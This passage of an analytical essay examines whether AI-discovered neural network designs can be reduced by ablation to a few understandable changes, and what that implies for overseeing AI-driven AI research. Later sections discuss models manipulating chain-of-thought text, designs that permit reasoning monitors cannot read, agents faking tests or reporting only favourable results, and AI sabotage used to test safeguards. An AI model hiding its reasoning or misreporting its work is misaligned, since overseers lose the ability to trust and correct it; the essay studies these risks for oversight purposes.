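| WikiText perplexity | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
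| Common-sense questions | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Retrieval, artificial texts | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Retrieval, real texts | – | – | 32.52 | 33.41 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, CFDN had the best result in every row, including against two other linear-attention designs. Its perplexity gains are reasonably consistent across the two model sizes, but every figure comes from a single training run.

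The search chose CFDN mainly for its retrieval gain over GDN2. On the quick retrieval test used during the search, CFDN scored 50.0% and GDN2 scored 28.9%. The published scores imply that this 21.1-point gap accounts for about three quarters of CFDN's search score of 1.04. The gap was 4 points in the full evaluation and 0.4 points at 1.3 billion parameters.

The quick retrieval test gives the model the first token of the answer and checks whether it would predict the rest, while the full test makes it write the whole answer. On the easiest task with texts of about 4,000 tokens, CFDN scored 98% on the quick test and 1% on the full one, while GDN2 scored 25% and 19% respectively. CFDN's average still rose because it did much better than GDN2 on some of the harder tasks.

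The quick common-sense test was also weak evidence. CFDN led GDN2 by 0.15 points, or three questions out of 2,048. Yet the agent reversed the order of the corrections because of common-sense and retrieval scores from these quick tests, even though the other order had given better perplexity. Even an accurate record of the agent's reasons can therefore be a poor guide to what the change does. Liu and colleagues scaled up only the final version, so their results don't show whether the reversal helps a larger model.

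### ASI-Arch: counting what agents mention

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that ran 1,773 experiments on linear-attention layers. It started from DeltaNet, a predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, and trained each candidate at 20 million parameters. Of these candidates, 1,350 passed the first filters. The researchers tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art in that comparison.

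Five of the 105 designs were trained at 1.3 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on 14 benchmarks ranged from 51.11% to 52.01%, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, so their gains over DeltaNet ranged from 0.07 to 0.97 points. The comparison somewhat favours the new designs. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, but the five designs process 18–32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet, so they had more training time.

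To find out what the successful designs had in common, Xu and colleagues had a language model read the stated motivations of all 1,773 designs. It extracted more than 5,000 mentions of components and sorted them into categories. The 105 best designs mainly used gates and convolutions, and rarely used exotic ideas such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

This analysis counted the components agents mentioned when they explained their designs, not the components in the code, and it did not test any component's effect by removing or adding it. A component could be common in the best designs because it helps, or because the designs are related. ASI-Arch always picked a parent from its ten highest-scoring designs, so any component of an early success had many chances to be copied. Among the 105 designs, about 78% of those found after the 900th experiment had parents found before it.

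Wan and colleagues also counted patterns, but in the cells themselves, and then trained new cells built from the pattern. The nearest equivalent in ASI-Arch is a transfer test, in which the system summarised regularities in the 105 designs as rules and applied them to three other families of recurrent layer. The table gives average accuracy at 340 million parameters.

| Version | GLA | Mamba2 | HGRN2 |
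|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 45.55 | 47.84 | 47.67 |
| Selected variant that follows the rules | 47.60 | 48.19 | 47.81 |
| Difference | 2.05 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The rules could have failed this test, so it's better evidence than the counts of mentions. But the gains for Mamba2 and HGRN2 are small, and reporting a selected variant favours lucky results. If the GLA baseline lacked a short convolution, much of GLA's large gain could come from adding one, as Allen-Zhu's experiments with Canon layers suggest. The published GLA design has none, and convolutions are among the components that the 105 designs use most. Training GLA with only a convolution added would test this explanation. Having the same system redesign GLA without the rules would show how much the rules contributed.

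*ASI-Evolve*, a later paper from the same group, reports the same 105 designs and draws a stronger conclusion. Xu and colleagues call adaptive routing "the key lever" for improving on DeltaNet. Adaptive routing sends information through several parallel paths, and the input determines how much each one contributes. All five large models do this in some form, but their results don't improve steadily with the amount of routing. The design with the most fine-grained routing gained only 0.07 points. The best design replaced competition between paths with an independent gate for each path.

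The two papers also report the same scores for the 1.3-billion-parameter models but different training lengths, 15 billion tokens in one and 100 billion in the other. Anyone repeating the comparison would have to check the training logs.

Designs from separate searches would be better material for counting, because a feature can't spread between them by inheritance. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable source, AIRA-Compose, in which 11 agents each searched for ways to combine basic computational blocks. The agents tested models with millions of parameters, and the researchers scaled up the best, arriving at 14 designs. Some use only transformer components and others mix in Mamba layers. At one billion parameters, the best transformer-only design beat the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.2 by 2.4%, and the best mixed design beat it by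 3.8%. These figures compare whole designs, not individual features. If different agents kept arriving at the same arrangement of blocks, it would be a good candidate to keep in a reduced design, though the agents may share habits learned from the same literature.

### Why a stated reason is only a hypothesis

During the search, an ASI-Arch agent called the Analyzer compares each new design with its parent and with other designs from the same parent to try to infer what each component contributed. Xu and colleagues describe this as approximating an ablation study without additional controlled runs.

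The method depends on related designs usually differing in one respect, but the agent that proposes designs is told to make "significant architectural modifications, not just tweaks". If a child has a new gate, a new convolution and a different way of combining paths, comparing it with its parent measures the combined effect of all three changes, which careful reading can't separate.

The Analyzer's instructions also require the precise mechanism behind every improvement and decline. Many of these differences must be noise, since each small model answered only 500 questions per benchmark. At a score of about 40%, that gives a standard error of about two percentage points. An agent that must explain every result will also explain chance differences, and later agents will treat those explanations as lessons.

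Even real differences between designs at 20 million parameters may not hold in larger models. The design with the highest benchmark score at that size, 40.69, ranked near the middle of the 105 designs tested at 340 million. The best design at 340 million had scored 37.03 at 20 million, barely above Gated DeltaNet's 36.60.

It also matters when an agent writes its reason. ASI-Arch tells the agent to write the code first and the motivation afterwards, so the motivation describes a choice already made. Liu and colleagues required the agent to argue before training that its design would help, which makes the argument a prediction that can fail. Most of these predictions failed, at least as judged by the overall score. In the main search, 41 trained designs had a trained parent, and only nine of them scored higher than the parent. In the three variants of the search, between 16% and 33% did. All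 of these designs had passed two reviews.

The arguments behind the nine successes may have been no better than those behind the other 32. Readers usually see only the arguments for the successes, which makes the reasoning look more reliable than it was. A higher score also doesn't confirm why a change helped, because another effect of the same change, such as the faster-learning vector in CFDN, could have produced the gain.

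One way to improve the record is to have agents state what would disprove their explanations. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) instructs its agents to give testable hypotheses about why each design should work, each with a condition that would disprove it. A condition such as "disproved if accuracy doesn't improve" tests only whether the change is useful, not why it works. For CFDN, a better condition would be "disproved if the matrix-first version does equally well once its vector takes larger steps", because the faster-learning explanation predicts that result and the priority explanation doesn't.

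### Autoresearch: a readable list with no short reduction

Some searches produce changes that are each easy to understand, but there are too many of them. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, the script-editing loop behind the benchmark of that name. He had an agent run it on nanochat, a small open-source language-model project that he had already tuned by hand. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, those 20 or so cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

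Most of the changes Karpathy lists are corrections. Attention was spread too widely because a normalisation step lacked a scaling factor. One set of embeddings lacked the regularisation it needed. The windows that limit how far back attention reaches were too narrow, and some of the optimizer's settings were poor. The agent also adjusted the schedule for weight decay (a gradual shrinking of the weights) and the starting values of the weights. An engineer can understand each change in a minute, and several are tuning rather than changes to the architecture.

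Karpathy also reported that the gains were additive and carried over to a larger model. That makes the bundle trustworthy, but it also makes it hard to reduce the bundle to a few changes, as was done with Primer. If the 20 changes contributed equally, each would cut training time by about 0.6%, and keeping two would save just over 1%. The contributions are surely unequal, but a rule that kept most of the gain would probably still have to list many of the changes.

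Small shares are also hard to measure. Suppose training time varies by 1% between runs (an invented figure). One run of each script would detect the full 11% saving, but detecting a 0.6% saving would take about 45 runs with the change and 45 without, by the formula given earlier. Testing all 20 changes one at a time against a shared baseline would take more than 900 runs, which is more than the original search used.

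A balanced set of combinations, like the one Sengupta used, would need far fewer runs, because every run provides evidence about all 20 changes. If interactions between changes are small, as Karpathy's report suggests, about 90 runs could estimate each change's effect as precisely as the 900 runs would.

Without such a test, we can't rule out that some of the 20 changes do nothing. The agent tried hundreds of changes and kept those with the best results, which favours lucky changes as well as good ones. Measuring all 20 together again removes this bias from the estimate of their total effect, but not from the estimates of how much each one contributes.

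The choice of measure also matters, because autoresearch scores every edit by prediction error alone. Liu and colleagues ran a version of their own search that scored designs in much the same way. It found a design with lower perplexity than CFDN on LAMBADA (46.4 against 52.3) but worse results on WikiText, common-sense questions and retrieval. A change that autoresearch rejected might still have improved one of those abilities.

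Later agents have improved the score on the autoresearch benchmark. Pepe and colleagues report that one built on Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968 bits per byte, below the best published result at the time. The score alone doesn't show whether the improvement came from one new idea or twenty small adjustments. Counting the kept edits and running a balanced test on them would show how many changes were made and how many mattered.

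## What reductions imply for understanding AI designed by AI

A search run by language models can try new designs far faster than engineers can invent them, and companies that build AI increasingly use AI for this work. If people can keep reducing the resulting designs to a few changes, they may be able to understand AI systems designed by other AI systems. The known reductions give some support to that hope, but they may have been easy cases.

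### Why reductions look like good news

A searched design is a program that people can read, edit and run again. Primer has 55 lines, and anyone with the code and enough compute can delete one, retrain the network and measure the loss. This test works equally well whether the line came from an engineer, a random mutation or a language model, so it doesn't depend on the designer being able or willing to explain the design truthfully.

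The known cases also reduced to familiar ideas. Squared ReLU is a gated unit with tied weights, and the best image cells relied on residual links and separable convolutions, which people had used for years. If AI systems mostly recombine what they learned from human research, later designs should reduce in the same way, and an engineer could learn what is new in a design in an afternoon.

Automated research can also leave better evidence than human research does. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examined two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which carry out a whole study from hypothesis to finished paper. It found several flaws in their work that readers could easily overlook, but that were much easier to detect with access to the logs and code than from the generated papers alone. This finding is about catching errors, and the paper is not optimistic overall, but it supports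 one step of the argument, that people can check what happened if a search keeps its full record.

Some proposals for governing AI research assume that people can understand the designs involved. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors question the staff responsible for a piece of research, who must answer without AI help. If the staff can't explain the work, the company pauses any release that depends on it. Staff must thoroughly understand the architecture and design, however much of the work AI did. Bodkin and colleagues worry that people are losing this understanding, but the audits make sense only if people can still gain it. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that people and AI should do AI research together, from ideas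 to experiments, and that this is a safer and more achievable goal than AI that improves itself. Reduction would suit such a partnership because people could use it to work out what matters in the designs AI finds.

### Why they may be a poor guide

The same cases can also be used to argue the opposite. Most come from small searches through spaces that people had filled with familiar parts, so the searches unsurprisingly found designs made of familiar parts. A more capable AI system might find designs that work for reasons no person has thought of. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares this prospect to chess engines, which play better than any person but whose calculations don't map onto human ideas about chess. It warns that AI could produce scientific theories that predict accurately but that scientists can't argue about, extend or recognise as failing. Network designs could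 be just as hard to understand. An ablation might show that removing a part raises the loss by 3% without showing when the part would stop working.

A successful test also doesn't show that we understand why a change works. Several groups have confirmed that squared ReLU beats plain ReLU, for example, but nobody has established why. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) makes the same point about verification in general.

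Even if each design is simple enough to understand, people may stop trying. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers the objection that science has always lost understanding and has coped. It replies that AI differs from earlier tools in two ways. First, AI can take over a task without anyone keeping the understanding that used to come with doing it. Second, AI can carry out the whole scientific cycle, including the checks by which people would have caught its mistakes, whereas earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results. On this view, scientists gradually lose understanding until, as a community, they can no longer analyze and dispute their own knowledge.

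Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is beyond an expert's understanding. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says that people are becoming less able and less willing to take real responsibility for research that models carry out. If that is right, it is not very reassuring that a good engineer could reduce a design in a week, because perhaps nobody will take the time to do it.

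### Are reducible designs typical?

Reducing a complicated design to two changes gives a clear result, which is easier to write up and more likely to be read than a finding that 40 changes all matter a little. The published cases may therefore overstate how often reduction works. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one searched design in five reduced neatly, and researchers published 80% of the neat cases and 10% of the others, two thirds of the published cases would be neat.

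Some results are messier. The Evolved Transformer's gain was spread over several changes, and the autoresearch agent kept about 20 small ones. But even these designs consisted of separate changes that a researcher could test. A circuit from the 1990s was much harder to break down this way.

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) used evolutionary search to design a circuit on a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided none. The circuit could use only 100 cells, which respond within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the signals they had to time. The search described each candidate by 1,800 bits and tested it on the real chip rather than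 in simulation. After two or three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output and discarded everything else, which left about half the circuit. Next, a program picked cells at random and clamped them, fixing each one's output at 0 or 1, and released any clamp that reduced performance. At the end, only 32 cells had to remain active.

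Some of those 32 cells were not on the traced diagram and had no connected path to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Clamping one of them severely degraded the circuit's performance, even though none of the neighbouring cells used its output. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also made errors when the chip was much warmer or cooler than during the search, and its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

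This is evidence for both sides. The wiring diagram was wrong about which cells were needed. The clamping test, a kind of ablation, was much more accurate and eliminated 68 of the 100 cells, but it did not explain how the remaining 32 told the tones apart.

Code is more trustworthy than a wiring diagram because it lists the ways one operation can affect another. Software can therefore delete the unused lines of Primer without changing its output. Code doesn't show the effects of the hardware it runs on, however. Rounding errors depend on how a chip does its arithmetic, and a search that scores designs by training time may keep a change only because it runs quickly on one kind of hardware. These effects are probably small for most network designs, but they would matter more if AI systems designed chips and networks together.

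Thompson also explains why human designs are easier to analyze. Engineers break a system into parts that they can understand one at a time, limit how the parts can interact, and repeat this at higher levels. Evolution can work without any of these steps. The people who built the cell search spaces imposed this kind of structure in advance, as did the Primer researchers when they divided the transformer into subprograms. How well a design can be reduced may therefore depend less on whether a person or a machine found it than on how much structure was imposed on the search. Language models learned to program from human code, so they tend to write in separate, named parts even when nothing requires it. But a search that rewards only performance does nothing to preserve this tendency.

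### Can the analysis keep pace, and who pays for it?

AI's share of AI research is growing quickly. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and about 30,000 agents worked on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it.

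OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar shift. Until June, AI agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025. According to AP (2026), the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. These figures cover all kinds of research, not just changes to network designs.

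However, people don't need to analyse every change that AI proposes. The autoresearch agent kept only about 3% of what it tried, and a company could reduce only the designs it decided to use. At small scale, the tests also take little compute. Each full training run in the Primer study took one chip for a day. Adding each of Primer's seven named changes to the seed, and removing each from the finished program, would require 16 designs, including the seed and the finished program themselves. Five runs of each would take 80 chip-days, or about 7% of the 1,146 that the search used.

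Testing twenty ablations of a company's largest model would require twenty more training runs of that size, which nobody will pay for. Any reduction of such a model will therefore have to rely on tests on smaller models.

A company that does these tests gives up something for them, because ablations and new ideas compete for the same compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, due to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

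software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a company moved 10% of its research compute to ablations and kept the same labour, its progress would slow by about 5% (0.9^0.45 ≈ 0.95). Moving 20% would slow it by about 10%. Both figures assume that ablations contribute nothing to progress. But ablations help a company drop useless parts and avoid building on lucky results, so the actual slowdown is probably smaller.

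Companies would probably not accept even a small slowdown while they are racing each other. A company has good commercial reasons to find out which changes improve its model, but little reason to study a change that does no visible harm. Reuters reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Anthropic called the figure conservative because work that served safety and capability equally was counted as capability work.

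Outsiders could do some of the analysis if they could see the designs. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access for its assessment, then exercised its right to redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold anything that could speed up other developers. A competitor would want a short, clear account of which design changes matter, so companies may be least willing to publish the best reductions. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. These evaluators would also need compute to run ablations.

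### What a test on loss can miss

Nearly all the reductions described so far use loss, perplexity or accuracy to decide whether a part matters. These are averages, and an average can hide a large change in rare behaviour. Suppose that one token in 100,000 comes from a passage where the model either admits a mistake or conceals it, and that a design change raises the loss on those tokens by 5, a drastic deterioration. The average loss rises by only 0.00005. If the noise between runs is 0.008, then by the formula given earlier, detecting the difference would take about 400,000 training runs of each design. Measuring the loss on those tokens alone would reveal it almost immediately, but a researcher would first have to think of doing so.

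Even ordinary abilities can get worse while loss improves. One search by language models found a design with better perplexity on one text collection but worse retrieval.

Written reasoning is an important case for safety. Many language models write out a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, and people or automatic monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. But Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that the company's "ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Advanced models can manipulate what they write, and they sometimes complete complex, multi-step tasks without writing any reasoning.

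A change to the design could plausibly let a model do more reasoning that people can't read, without affecting perplexity. A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in one pass through its layers, so for longer reasoning it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. If a design fits more steps into each pass, the model can write down less. Predicting the next word of ordinary text seldom takes a long chain of steps, so two designs could have the same perplexity and still differ a good deal in how much unwritten reasoning they allow.

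Allen-Zhu's experiments with Canon layers come close to an example. The layers made models much better at following chains of links without writing out the steps, but in the first experiments on real text, their effect on standard benchmarks was mostly too small to distinguish from noise. The experiments did not measure how easily a monitor could follow a model's reasoning, so the worry about monitoring is still only an argument.

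A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes two milestones that involve different kinds of understanding. One would be that people can't understand how a model works at all. The other would be that the model stops reasoning in writing, which would leave people no reasoning to read even if they understood how the model works. Reducing a design helps people understand how a model works, but it may not help them follow its reasoning at all.

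Reducing a design could also make the model harder to monitor. Suppose a design passes all its long-range information through a small memory that a monitor can read. A researcher finds that replacing the memory with a wider, simpler path leaves the loss unchanged, and adopts the shorter design. The reduction is successful by the usual standard, but the monitor can no longer read the long-range information.

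### A two-line design and billions of weights

The feed-forward layer with squared ReLU fits on two lines:

*h* = max(*W*₁*x*, 0)²

*y* = *W*₂*h*

An engineer can understand everything in these lines, but the lines don't specify the numbers in *W*₁ and *W*₂, which training determines. If *x* has 8,192 entries and *h* has 32,768, the two matrices hold about 537 million numbers. A model with 48 such layers has nearly 26 billion, not counting those in attention.

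For example, suppose *x* is a single number and *W*₂ is 1. If *W*₁ is 1, the layer turns 2 into 4 and −2 into 0. If *W*₁ is −1, it turns 2 into 0 and −2 into 4. The code is the same, but the first layer responds only to positive inputs and the second only to negative ones. Similarly, a company could train one design on two datasets and get one model that reports security flaws and another that exploits them, and no ablation of the design could distinguish the two models.

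Designers don't write a system's behaviour into its code, and nobody can yet read that behaviour from the code and its huge array of tuned numbers, according to a paper by Judge, Nitzberg and Russell that Bodkin and colleagues quote. The proposed audits would require staff to show a deep understanding of the architecture, but only the limited understanding that prevails in the industry of the model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour. A team could therefore reduce its design perfectly and pass the audit without being able to explain why the trained model gave a particular answer.

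In this respect, the trained weights resemble Thompson's circuit more than the code does. Training adjusts the weights to improve an overall score, and little in that process keeps the parts separate or their interactions simple.

A readable design still helps researchers study the weights, because the design limits what the weights can do and suggests where to look. In a standard language model, no setting of the weights lets a position use text that comes after it. A recurrent layer with a fixed-size memory can't keep every detail of a long document. Someone who knows that a model has short convolutions on its keys will look there for the first half of an induction head, which would otherwise sit in an earlier layer. Researchers wouldn't have this guidance with an unfamiliar design, so it is worth reducing the design even though most of the work of understanding the model would remain.

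### When AI systems run the ablations

The obvious way to keep pace with AI-designed networks is to have AI do the analysis too. Ablations suit agents because they are repetitive, well defined and easy to score. An agent can run hundreds of them and log each one.

An agent can get a reduction wrong in ways that look right. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* studied four kinds of failure that could each spoil a reduction: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures, and selecting results after seeing them. The last is especially easy to miss. If an agent compares a useless change with the baseline ten times, at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one comparison will look significant. If the agent reported only that comparison, the change would seem to matter. Bodkin and colleagues also list incomplete implementations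 and faked tests among the known problems with AI output. For example, an agent that only half removes a part will measure too small an effect.

Choosing which ablations to run also takes judgement. *AblationBench* (2025) tests this skill by having agents plan five ablations in one task and two in another. Language models then judge the plans, though imperfectly. The best combination of judges reached a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The benchmark covers only planning, and an agent with a good plan can still make mistakes when writing the code or interpreting the results.

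Errors are most likely to go unnoticed if one model proposes a change, designs the test, writes the code and explains the result, because a mistake at the start will probably carry through every later stage. Using a different model for the tests helps, though two models trained on the same literature may make the same mistakes.

Several precautions would make the results easier to trust. The agent could commit to a list of designs, random seeds and measures before training begins, then report every run on the list. The researchers could avoid telling it which change they hope will matter. They could also plant changes whose effects they already know, such as multiplying a value by a constant that the next layer can undo. With five planted changes, each as likely to be useful as not, an agent that guessed would get all five right only about 3% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues describe a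 related proposal, oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage research to test whether the company's safeguards detect it.

Researchers could also repeat a random sample of the runs. If a fraction *p* of the runs are faulty, the chance of catching at least one in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Bodkin and colleagues use the same calculation for their audits. A 99% chance of finding a faulty item takes 17 checks when a quarter of the items are faulty and 90 when 5% are. Researchers should choose the sample after the agent has submitted its results, so that it can't take more care over the runs they will check.

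A simpler safeguard for the main result is to have a person train the seed, the searched design and the reduced design and compare them. Finding a good reduction may take hundreds of runs, but this check takes only 15 with five runs of each design, and it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or competence. It can confirm that the reduced design keeps the gain, but not that the agent's explanation of the gain is correct or that the discarded parts had no other effects.

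### Making a reduction more informative

Two useful practices take little extra work. One is to run insertion tests as well as ablations, since either can mislead when changes depend on each other. The other is to remove all the supposedly useless parts at once. Thompson found that clamping certain cells had effects that were too small to detect one at a time but quite noticeable together. The same could happen in a network. If the noise between runs is 0.008, ten parts that each improve the loss by 0.003 would all look useless, and confirming any one of them would take more than 100 runs of each design. Removing all ten would raise the loss by 0.03 if their effects add up, which is enough to detect with a few runs.

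Rebuilding from a written rule is a more demanding test. Researchers write down what they think matters, and someone who has not seen the searched design builds several new ones from that description alone. If these perform well, the rule is enough to produce the gain, as it was for the random image cells. The exercise also tests whether the researchers understand the design, because it is hard to write a usable rule for a design they have only approved. The auditors that Bodkin and colleagues propose could ask for such a rule and test it.

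Testing at two or more model sizes helps catch changes whose benefit fades as models grow, like Primer's wider feed-forward layer. If a change improves the loss by 0.05 at 100 million parameters and by 0.02 at a billion, it can't be counted on to help at 100 billion. Two sizes can show the direction of the trend, though not its shape, and a company that already trains models of several sizes may be able to run the second test at little extra cost.

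To learn anything about safety, researchers would have to measure behaviour as well as loss for the seed, the searched design and the reduced one. One measure is how often a monitor catches misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Another is how much accuracy drops when the model must answer without writing any reasoning. If accuracy drops much less for the new design than for the seed, at equal loss and with the same further training, the new design probably makes the model less dependent on reasoning that people can read. Very small models reason too poorly for these measures to be informative, so the tests need larger models, which makes this the most expensive of the practices. A company could limit the cost by testing only the three whole designs at the larger size, and looking for the part responsible only if their behaviour differed.
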